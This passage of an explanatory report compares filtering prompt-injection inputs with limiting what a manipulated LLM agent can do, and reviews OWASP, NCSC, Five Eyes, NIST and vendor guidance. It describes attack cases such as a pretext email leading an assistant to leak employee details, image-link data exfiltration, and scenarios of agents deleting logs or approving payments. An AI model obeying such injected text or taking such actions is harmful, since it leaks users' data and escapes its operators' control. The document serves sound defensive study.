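# Filtering inputs versus limiting impact: what LLM security guidance recommends and how good its evidence is

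## Prompt injection and the two ways of defending against it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application is software that passes text to such a model and uses the output, such as a chatbot, a translation service or a program that scores job applications. Developers can also give the model tools, which are functions it can call, for example to query a database or send an email. An application that chooses and carries out actions through tools is called an agent.

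Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM application do something its user or developer did not ask for. The text can come from the user or from a web page, document or email that the application processes. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications, although recorded incidents were relatively few (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

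According to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), by the company Preamble, Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI, which made GPT-3, on 3 May 2022. The weakness became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and the developer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

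Developers can respond in two ways. They can try to prevent the manipulation by screening the text that reaches the model or teaching the model to ignore stray instructions. Or they can assume that some attempts will succeed and restrict what a manipulated application can do.

### One text for instructions and content

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the application joins the page's text to the user's request and gives the model the combined text as its input (Microsoft, 2025, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*). This input also includes the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and an agent adds the result of each tool call as it works. Software then turns all of this into tokens, numbers that stand for fragments of text. Willison pointed out in May 2023 that quotation marks or a warning line around the web page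 become more numbers in the same sequence.

Current chat models receive tags that mark which text comes from the system, the user and the model itself. But in a paper Willison discusses, researchers found that models also judge where text comes from by its style. When they slightly reworded attack texts to look less like the usual content of a tagged role, the average attack success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%.

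Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar problem that web developers met decades ago. In SQL injection (SQL is a language for querying databases), an attacker types database commands into a form field, and poorly written code pastes them into a query that the database executes. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with a placeholder and supply the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a model interface that would take instructions and data as separate inputs. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of LLMs.

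### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the application reads for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion engines. It describes several ways to deliver the text, including a public web page that a search is likely to retrieve, an email to the victim, and a snippet that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chatbot. The text can be invisible to people, such as white letters on a white background, and still reach the model. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection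 (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV so that a recruiter's system approves it.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the access the application already grants them, while in indirect injection they use the victim's access, which may include a mailbox or a company's files.

A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model produce what its developer forbids. It targets the model's safety training and needs no tools or third-party content, whereas prompt injection targets the application built around the model. Usage of the terms varies. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards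 and Technology (NIST) placed it under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which Willison called a misclassification. Microsoft's *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) used "jailbreak" for direct attacks in general. Readers therefore cannot infer from a vendor's jailbreak figures how its product handles a malicious email.

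### A malicious email, from arrival to leaked data

An assistant might be able to read and search a user's whole mailbox and send messages in the user's name. Each morning the user asks it to summarise new messages. One day a stranger sends an email that looks like routine office correspondence but instructs the assistant to find a colleague's salary details and send them to an outside address.

Greshake and colleagues foresaw attacks on assistants of this type in 2023, and outside researchers have since reported one against ChatGPT. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces the 2025 email used in that attack. The email was disguised as a follow-up about restructuring materials and was designed to obtain an employee's name and address. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request, but OpenAI does not give the number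 of attempts.

One defence is a filter, which classifies inputs or outputs as malicious or harmless and blocks the malicious ones. Here it would scan the email before the assistant's model receives it. Microsoft offers a filter called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. OpenAI writes that such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks. An email that tells a plausible lie contains no telltale string, so recognising it as an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it.

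If the email passes, the application joins its text to the prompt, and the model may either summarise the stranger's instructions or carry them out. Model hardening means training or prompting the model to ignore injected instructions. Microsoft developed a prompting method called Spotlighting, which alters outside text so that the model can tell it apart. The application puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special mark throughout it, or encodes it, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything inside it. On training, OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. OpenAI gives no figure, and its claim doesn't cover attacks it never learned of.

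If the model does follow the stranger's instructions, it calls the search tool to find the salary details. Protection then comes mainly from impact constraints, which are limits on what the system can reach or do that hold even when an attacker has manipulated the model. The most general is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. Summarising today's messages does not require searching ten years of archives, so a developer can leave out the search tool, and an attacker then has much less to steal. Microsoft describes a finer-grained version for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, in which administrators label sensitive files and can bar the assistant from summarising them. David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model that processes text from some party should have its privileges reduced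 to that party's. A stranger has no right to search the user's mailbox, so the assistant could not search it while handling a stranger's email.

Once the model has the salary details, it calls the send tool. An allow-list, a fixed list of permitted recipients, would stop the message if the list contained only colleagues' addresses. Human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before it runs, might also stop it. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. A cap permits an action but limits its amount. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service agent, human or AI, whose refunds a separate system keeps below a set amount. The developer of the email assistant might cap the number of new recipients per day. The colleague's salary details would still leak, but the cap would slow the spread of the malicious email if the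 assistant tried to forward it to everyone in the address book. Greshake and colleagues likened this form of spread to a computer worm.

Removing the send tool would not prevent every leak. If the user reads the assistant's answers in a web browser, the model can include an image whose web address contains the stolen data. The browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image, without the user clicking anything. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this type, Microsoft blocked the technique outright. For agents that run code, developers can use a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to files, the network and programs, so that an attempt to contact an unknown server fails.

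### The confused deputy

The assistant had permission to take every harmful step in the email example. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged component that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

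Customers at Tymshare could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Staff gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data.

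Hardy argues that the code for writing the output was originally correct and became wrong only when staff added the new permission. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. His solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user who wanted output in the billing file would have had to supply a capability for that file, and would not have had one.

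The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority over the mailbox, it reads text from strangers, and an ordinary tool call doesn't show whose instructions led to it. Hardy could fix the compiler by having it state explicitly which authority it was using. An LLM, which David C calls "inherently confusable", is harder to fix this way, so developers are left with controlling how much authority the assistant has.

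### Lowering the chance and lowering the harm

A rough formula shows where each defence acts:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt manipulates the model × harm when it does

Filters and model hardening reduce the chance of manipulation, while impact constraints reduce the harm that follows from it. The difference grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a filter and a hardened model together stop 99 of every 100 malicious emails, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 emails then has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, should do better. If the assistant can write only to colleagues, the send tool won't deliver data to an outside address, however many emails the attacker sends. The attacker could still distort the morning summary, or have the assistant send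 colleagues a fraudulent link under the user's name.

Microsoft also distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Filters and hardening are probabilistic, while allow-lists and withheld tools are deterministic if the developer has implemented them correctly. Human approval is harder to classify, because the application can block every message until someone clicks to approve it but cannot ensure that they read it first.

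Checks on outgoing data are also hard to classify as filtering or limiting impact. OpenAI built a mechanism called Safe Url for cases in which an attacker has already manipulated the model. It is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and it then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. Like a filter, it depends on detection and can miss things. But it only has to detect that information is leaving, not that the original email was malicious, and the email's persuasiveness does not affect that. A classifier that judges whether an outgoing message looks suspicious is closer to an ordinary filter, because an attacker who controls the model can have it write something innocuous. A practical test is whether the defence would still hold if the attacker dictated every word the model produced.

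Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) covers another mixed case, an experimental method that marks data differently from instructions inside the model. The application decides which text counts as data, much as in a parameterised query, but the model still has to be trained to treat that text as data. The method therefore belongs with model hardening for now.

### What the evidence has to settle

OpenAI states that systems designed to constrain the impact of manipulation are effective, but its post contains no measurements of the effect. Determining whether such constraints protect better than filtering requires comparing the two, usually by attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Results against adaptive attackers are stronger evidence than results on a fixed list of old attacks, because a real attacker can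 change tactics.

Both approaches can also make the system less useful to honest users. A filter wrongly blocks some harmless inputs, and the share it blocks is its false positive rate. A constraint removes abilities that honest users want, which lowers utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes. For example, removing an assistant's search tool prevents it from leaking the archive but also from finding last year's invoice. Approvals take up the user's time and attention.

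It is also unclear whether limiting impact can replace filtering or only add to it. Microsoft uses both, and the answer may depend on the task. If an assistant only summarises, the developer can remove its send tool with almost no loss of usefulness. But an assistant that uses old correspondence to answer strangers' enquiries has to read untrusted mail, search the archive and write to outside addresses. The developer can remove few of its abilities, and so has to rely more on the filter and on the model's own resistance to injected instructions.

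## What security agencies and standards bodies recommend

Public advice on prompt injection comes mainly from OWASP, national cyber security agencies and standards bodies. None of it is legally binding, although a customer can write a standard into a contract. OWASP ranks risks, the NCSC's post argues for a way of thinking about the problem, and ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets requirements that companies can check themselves against.

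### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, written by security practitioners, describes ten risks and suggests measures against each. In the 2025 entry on prompt injection, OWASP wrote that it was "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention" (quoted in pidsec's blog post *OWASP LLM01:2025*) because of the element of chance in how models work. OWASP suggested seven measures, including filtering inputs and outputs, enforcing least privilege and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, but did not indicate which a developer should rely on most.

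The 2025 edition covers the consequences of manipulation under a separate heading. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to go wrong. Causes include prompt injection and ordinary mistakes by a poor model. Limiting what an application can do therefore also protects against accidents, which an injection filter does not do.

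OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, permission or autonomy. An application has too much functionality when the model can call tools that do more than its task requires. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may choose a third-party tool that can also change and delete them, or may forget to disconnect a tool after an early trial. An application has too much permission when a tool uses an account with more access than the tool needs. A tool that only needs to read a database may log in with an account that can also alter records, and a tool meant to open one user's files may use an account that can open everybody's. An application has too much autonomy when it takes high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming them.

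OWASP's own example is a mail-summarising assistant much like the one described earlier, with a remedy for each cause. The developer could use a tool that can only read mail, connect to the mail service through a login that permits only reading, or require the user to review every draft and press "send". The first two overlap, which is useful because the read-only login still prevents the assistant from sending mail if the developer overlooks a sending function in the tool.

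That example reflects a wider recommendation to decide outside the model whether an action is allowed. OWASP tells developers to have the mail server or database check every request against a policy. It also prefers narrow tools to open-ended ones. An application that has to save a file should have a tool that only writes files, because a manipulated model could do far more with a tool that runs any system command. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce damage but don't prevent it.

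OWASP barely mentions filtering in its entry on excessive agency, and includes sanitizing inputs only as part of general good practice in writing software. It cites an account of data leaking from private Slack channels and a design by Willison that divides work between two models. These sources show that attacks are possible and that alternatives exist, but OWASP gives no measurements in the entry of how much any of the limits it recommends reduces successful attacks.

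OWASP (2026) published the next edition on 3 August 2026. Prompt injection stayed first and sensitive information disclosure stayed second, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third. The new edition settles the order of priorities that the 2025 entry on prompt injection left open. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the security vendor Invicti, quotes OWASP's advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP advises developers to instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP considers the most effective approach to prompt injection to be assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

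Two smaller changes apply the same idea. OWASP widened its 2025 entry on leaked system prompts to cover all hidden context, including tool descriptions and policy text. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that outsiders can discover this material and should not rely on it alone to enforce permissions. A line in the system prompt that forbids an action is therefore not an impact constraint in OWASP's terms. OWASP also extended its entry on mishandled output, even though the entry fell from fifth place to tenth. It now covers programs that automatically load outside resources named in a model's answer, which is how an image address can leak data.

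The ranking is weaker evidence than the advice that accompanies it. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners supplies three-quarters of the ranking's weight and recorded incidents supply the rest. The vote and the incidents agree closely about excessive agency, which suggests that the risk is real. But a high rank indicates how serious a problem is, not whether the proposed remedy works.

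### The NCSC's argument

The NCSC's main contribution is a blog post from 8 December 2025 by David C, its Technical Director for Platforms Research. The post has no legal force, and David C presents some of its strongest claims in the first person, as his own argument. He writes for security professionals, many of whom know SQL injection well and, in his experience, assume that prompt injection is similar.

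He acknowledges the resemblance. The same confusion of data and instructions occurs in cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets code to run in another person's web browser. But in these older cases the computer already processes instructions and data differently. In SQL, the database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries work because they enforce this distinction.

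An LLM only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C concludes that filters, training and the marking of outside text are all attempts to add one. He therefore proposes treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", whose weakness engineers can manage but not repair.

David C infers from the lack of a built-in boundary that no complete fix exists, but his confidence in this varies. In one place he argues that the risk "can't be mitigated", and elsewhere he writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. His argument is also about whether a complete fix is possible, not how often attacks succeed. A model without a firm boundary might still resist most attacks after suitable training, and only tests can show how many it resists.

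If some risk always remains, designers have to ask how much damage an attack could do. David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the application's tools, since a manipulated model can effectively give them that access. He then recommends concentrating on deterministic, non-LLM safeguards that constrain what the system can do, "rather than just attempting to prevent malicious content reaching the LLM". He still sees a role for making attacks harder, and mentions Microsoft's techniques for marking outside text as one way to do so.

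David C is warier of deny-lists, which block text containing known attack phrases, because an attacker can always reword a phrase to avoid the list. This objection is strongest against fixed lists of words, since a filter trained on many examples may recognise some rewordings. He does not claim that all detection is useless, but he tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

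In his scheme, monitoring is meant to detect an attack before it works. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and early ones may cause tool calls that fail, so a team that logs failed calls and responds to them could notice the attack in time. The team first needs to know what normal use looks like and what an attacker would want from the system.

His most restrictive recommendation is to give up some projects. If a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all these measures, the task may not be a good use for an LLM. He supports the warning with the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the problem. Defaults improved only after a decade of compromises and data leaks, and he fears that developers of AI applications will repeat the pattern.

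This post has some of the clearest links to experimental research of any public advice. David C links to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, and to the paper on CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that limits what a manipulated model can do. He quotes no results from either, so the strength of his case depends partly on how sound those studies are.

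### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), including the NCSC and two US agencies, issued joint guidance. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is for government, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It carries a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice.

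The agencies first advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also ask organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, such as dropping a process that has little value. The agencies' advice is similar to David C's on unsuitable uses but broader, because it applies to every agent until security practices and standards mature.

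The agencies rely on invented scenarios to discuss privilege. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the company is slow to notice. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

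The agencies recommend that an agent have only the privileges its task requires, and that credentials for high-impact actions exist only when the agent needs them. The system should check permission at every request, because a decision made at start-up can go out of date. To contain failures, the agencies advise organisations to separate high-risk agents from other systems. They also advise denying agents the ability to alter logs. Another scenario shows why logs need this protection: an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall records, and the agent deletes the records because its permissions allow it.

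The agencies recommend human approval before high-impact actions, and they want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need it. They also acknowledge that an agent can work faster than people can monitor it, which is a problem for this recommendation. They do not estimate how often a tired or hurried reviewer would approve a harmful action.

The agencies discuss filters under input management, where they write that strong input controls "can partially mitigate many common risks" and recommend checking all inputs and adding prompt injection filters. Elsewhere they advise training agents on examples of attacks and using software that detects prohibited behaviour. They do not rank these measures against limits on privilege. Their general principle is defence in depth, the use of several overlapping controls so that a single failure does not expose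 the whole system. Only three of the roughly one hundred practices they recommend come under input management, but this count indicates emphasis rather than a deliberate ranking by importance.

Unlike David C, the agencies never claim that prompt injection is impossible to fix. Their closing advice is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This advice does not rank containment against filtering.

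The agencies also recommend deny-lists, which they present as hard constraints on an agent. In the NCSC's warning, David C objects to a different use of deny-lists, blocking suspicious phrases in the text a model reads. A list of forbidden actions does not depend on how an attacker words an email, but it can still omit a dangerous action. The agencies separately recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools, which fails more safely when someone forgets an item.

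The guidance contains no test results for filters or constraints. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support their points with scenarios and refer readers to frameworks such as OWASP's lists and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. They write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agent security and system architectures. This applies to the privilege controls they favour as much as to filters. Their advice therefore rests mostly on principles that security engineers have long used for other software.

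### ETSI, NIST and the German and French agencies

ETSI's 2025 specification TS 104 223 sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. David C arranged his recommendations to match it. ETSI has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which the Five Eyes agencies list among their resources. Both versions cover AI systems in general, from design to disposal. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and to assess the risks of granting them. It separately requires checks on data and inputs, but does not tell a company which requirement to favour if it cannot do both well. Standards of this type prescribe measures and do not report experiments on them.

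NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), is a non-binding reference work that names and classifies attacks and the known responses to them. NIST reports that existing measures against indirect prompt injection do not fully protect against every technique. It suggests that designers may assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted sources and design accordingly, for instance by using several models with different permissions. OWASP took a similar position in 2026, though NIST offers it as an option. The taxonomy draws on the research literature, so it is more closely tied to experiments than the Five Eyes guidance is.

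In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents, including ways to limit and monitor their access to the systems around them. In February it announced an initiative on standards for agents. The January request indicates that NIST regards limits on access as a serious defence, but it contains no recommendation to use them.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* in August 2025. A zero-trust system verifies each request instead of trusting users or components merely because they are inside the network. The two agencies apply this approach to LLM applications through access controls, restrictions on input and output, sandboxes and monitoring. They advise against running such systems fully autonomously without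 human oversight. Their principles include filtering alongside limits on impact, and are not legally binding.

### How far the advice agrees

| Source and status | Filters | Limits on impact | Order of priority | Evidence it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 edition; voluntary | One of seven measures against prompt injection | Fewer tools, narrower permissions, human approval | None stated for prompt injection | Reported attacks and proposed designs |
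| OWASP, 3 August 2026; voluntary | Not the main defence | Limit what the model may do and what its output can reach | Constraints first | Practitioners' vote and recorded incidents |
| David C for the NCSC, 8 December 2025; blog post | Can make attacks harder; avoid deny-lists of phrases | Deterministic safeguards; drop unsuitable uses | Constraints first | Technical argument and links to research |
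| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 1 May 2026; joint guidance | A partial mitigation | Least privilege, isolation, low-risk tasks only | Emphasis on constraints, no ranking against filters | Scenarios and other frameworks |
| ETSI, TS 104 223 and EN 304 223; voluntary standards | Checks on data and inputs | Only necessary permissions | Lists both | Requirements, no test results |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025; reference work | Incomplete protection | Design for the possibility of injection | Suggests constraints as an option | Research literature |
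| BSI and ANSSI, August 2025; joint guidance | Restrictions on input and output | Access controls, sandboxes, oversight | Lists both | Security principles |

Only OWASP's 2026 edition and the NCSC post clearly rank constraints above filters. The Five Eyes agencies lean the same way, judging by how much space they give to privileges and by their restriction of use to low-risk tasks. NIST leaves the choice to the designer, and ETSI, BSI and ANSSI ask for both kinds of defence without comparing them. All of these bodies recommend some limit on access and none presents filtering as sufficient on its own, but they do not all conclude that constraints work better.

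The documents are also not independent. The NCSC co-signed the Five Eyes guidance, so that guidance and the NCSC's own advice are not separate judgements. David C cites OWASP for the importance of prompt injection and ETSI for the structure of his advice. ETSI's specification grew out of a UK government code of practice that the NCSC helped to develop. The Five Eyes agencies refer readers to OWASP, NIST and ETSI, but caution that OWASP's LLM list may miss attacks specific to agents.

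Some of these documents also rely on the same researchers. David C draws on a discussion involving Willison and thanks Rehberger for helping with the post, while OWASP's references on excessive agency include Willison's two-model design and an article on confused deputies from Rehberger's blog. Agreement within a small expert community is weaker evidence than agreement among groups that worked separately, though the community may still be right.

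OWASP also has commercial ties. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) named four new sponsors from the security industry, and Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. These ties do not all favour filters, because companies that sell controls for agents have as much reason to welcome advice that puts constraints first as filter vendors have to resist it. Zenity, another security company that supports the project, used the announcement to argue for limiting what a fooled agent can reach.

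The agreement is still some evidence for limiting what a manipulated application can do, because the bodies reached similar advice in different ways. David C argues from how LLMs process text, OWASP compared its members' views with recorded incidents, and the Five Eyes agencies applied established access rules to a new type of software. None of this work includes a test of the same attacks against one system with a filter and another with limits on impact, so it cannot show how much safer the second system would be.

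## What AI vendors recommend and build

AI vendors also build assistants and browsers on their models, so their security posts describe defences in working products. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic all accept that some injections will get past their models. They differ in how they limit the damage and how much they still rely on filters and training.

### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

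Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, in which an agent can click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, OpenAI (2025) concluded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up information or access, for example by phoning an employee and posing as the IT department.

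The December post is mostly about model hardening. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding successful attacks. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a record of how the agent would reason and act on reading it. The attacking model can revise the injection several times before finalizing it. One attack it found used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI has since trained the agent against newly discovered attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

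In March 2026 OpenAI put more weight on limiting damage and explained the comparison with social engineering. Early injections could be plain commands, such as a line addressed to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and models that had not seen such text in training often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring these commands, attackers began adding pretexts. OpenAI's example is the 2025 restructuring email described earlier, which worked 50% of the time in testing. The email refers to a meeting the week before, places its request among ordinary office tasks, and claims that the assistant already has full authorisation to send employee details to a compliance system. OpenAI tested it with one user request, to research the day's emails for information about a new-employee process, so the result shows that a pretext can work but doesn't measure how often attacks on ChatGPT succeed.

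OpenAI uses this email to argue against relying on "AI firewalling", which means placing filters between the agent and the outside world. To judge the email correctly, a filter might need to know whether the meeting took place and whether the company has such a compliance system. OpenAI supports its claim that these products usually miss fully developed attacks with this argument and example, and doesn't name any filter it tested.

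OpenAI bases its alternative on customer service. A support worker acts for an employer but deals with customers, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects someone to get round them eventually, so other systems cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human would have in the agent's position, and to build those. The analogy works well for refunds, which can be capped, but is less helpful for confidential files, where a single leak may do all the harm.

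### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI combines this view with source-sink analysis, an established method in software security. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the email assistant, a stranger's message is a source and the send tool is a sink. Even if developers cannot tell which messages are malicious, they can still find every path from outside text to a sink and put a check on each one.

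OpenAI's Safe Url guards one kind of sink, the loading of web addresses. A website's operator can see the full address that a visitor requests, including any private data that a manipulated agent has added to it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough to prevent this. Many trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, which an attacker may exploit. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

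Safe Url therefore checks the exact address:

1. A crawler, similar to a search engine's, records public web addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. An address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
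4. If the address is missing, the software either tells the agent to try another route or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The user then decides whether to open it.

OpenAI does not explain in either post how the software chooses between blocking and asking. It applies the mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information from many sources. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that looks for unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

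OpenAI claims only that the lookup prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or hostile instructions. Small leaks may also remain possible. Microsoft points out that an attacker can extract one bit of information by making an application either call a tool or not. In principle, the choice between two public pages could also carry a bit.

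### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous when an agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent lacks any one of them, an attacker cannot use it to steal private data.

Willison wrote mainly for people who assemble their own agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A user might add one tool that reads private files and another that opens web pages. Each supplier may have secured its own product, but neither controls how the user combines them. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

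Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule, named after a similar policy in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

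Meta's rule covers some damage that involves no theft, because changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session must not operate autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. A new session begins when the agent restarts without the earlier text.

The email assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, searches the mailbox and sends mail. Meta works through a nearly identical assistant, and its three remedies have very different costs:

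| Capability to remove | What the developer changes | What the user loses | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from new customers, job applicants and other strangers | Write from a trusted sender's hijacked account |
| Private data | The assistant works in a test environment without the real mailbox | Nearly everything, since the mail is itself private | Use the assistant to send unwanted messages |
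| Free sending | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves a draft | Automatic replies to strangers | Distort the summary, or hope the user approves without reading |

For most users, the third change reduces usefulness the least. Willison likewise considers external communication the easiest of his three capabilities to remove without making a system much less useful. The developer would still have to block other ways for data to leave the application, including images and links in the assistant's answers.

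Meta says the rule deterministically reduces the severity of risks. That describes a fixed list of recipients well, but it describes user approval less well because, as Meta acknowledges, a user may blindly confirm a warning. Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that developers still need to apply least privilege.

The rule allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without private data, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Text from the web may still influence the agent, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds.

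### Google's layers in Chrome

A browser agent is hard to fit within Meta's rule because it reads unfamiliar pages, works inside the user's accounts and clicks buttons. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, a series of checks around the model that plans the agent's actions. Google hardens this model by using a form of Spotlighting and training it on known attacks. Parker, a member of the Chrome security team, still calls the model "inherently vulnerable" because it reads web content.

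A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes and rejects any that do not serve the user's stated goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker cannot use a page to give it instructions directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner tries again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

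Google's design also restricts which websites the agent can use. Suppose a user asks it to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a grocer. Chrome would let the agent read the recipe site, and both read and act on the grocer's site. It would block the agent from the user's bank site, even if a malicious page contained instructions to go there. The component that decides which sites are relevant does not read untrusted web content either. Google initially built a simpler version, which tracks only the sites where the agent can both read and act.

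Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking and medical information. It also asks before the agent signs in with a stored password, which the model cannot see. Parker is more cautious about purchases and messages, writing that the agent "will try to pause" before them. A filter checks every page for injections while the agent works, and a deterministic check limits the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, much as Safe Url does.

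The limits on websites combine the two kinds of defence. Chrome can enforce the boundary strictly, but when the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of the critic, which is a model and can make mistakes, judges whether the site is relevant. A harmful action, such as paying the wrong account when the user has asked to pay a bill, might also look reasonable from its description alone. Google tests the whole system with automatically generated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches, but Parker reports no attack success rates.

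### Microsoft's labels

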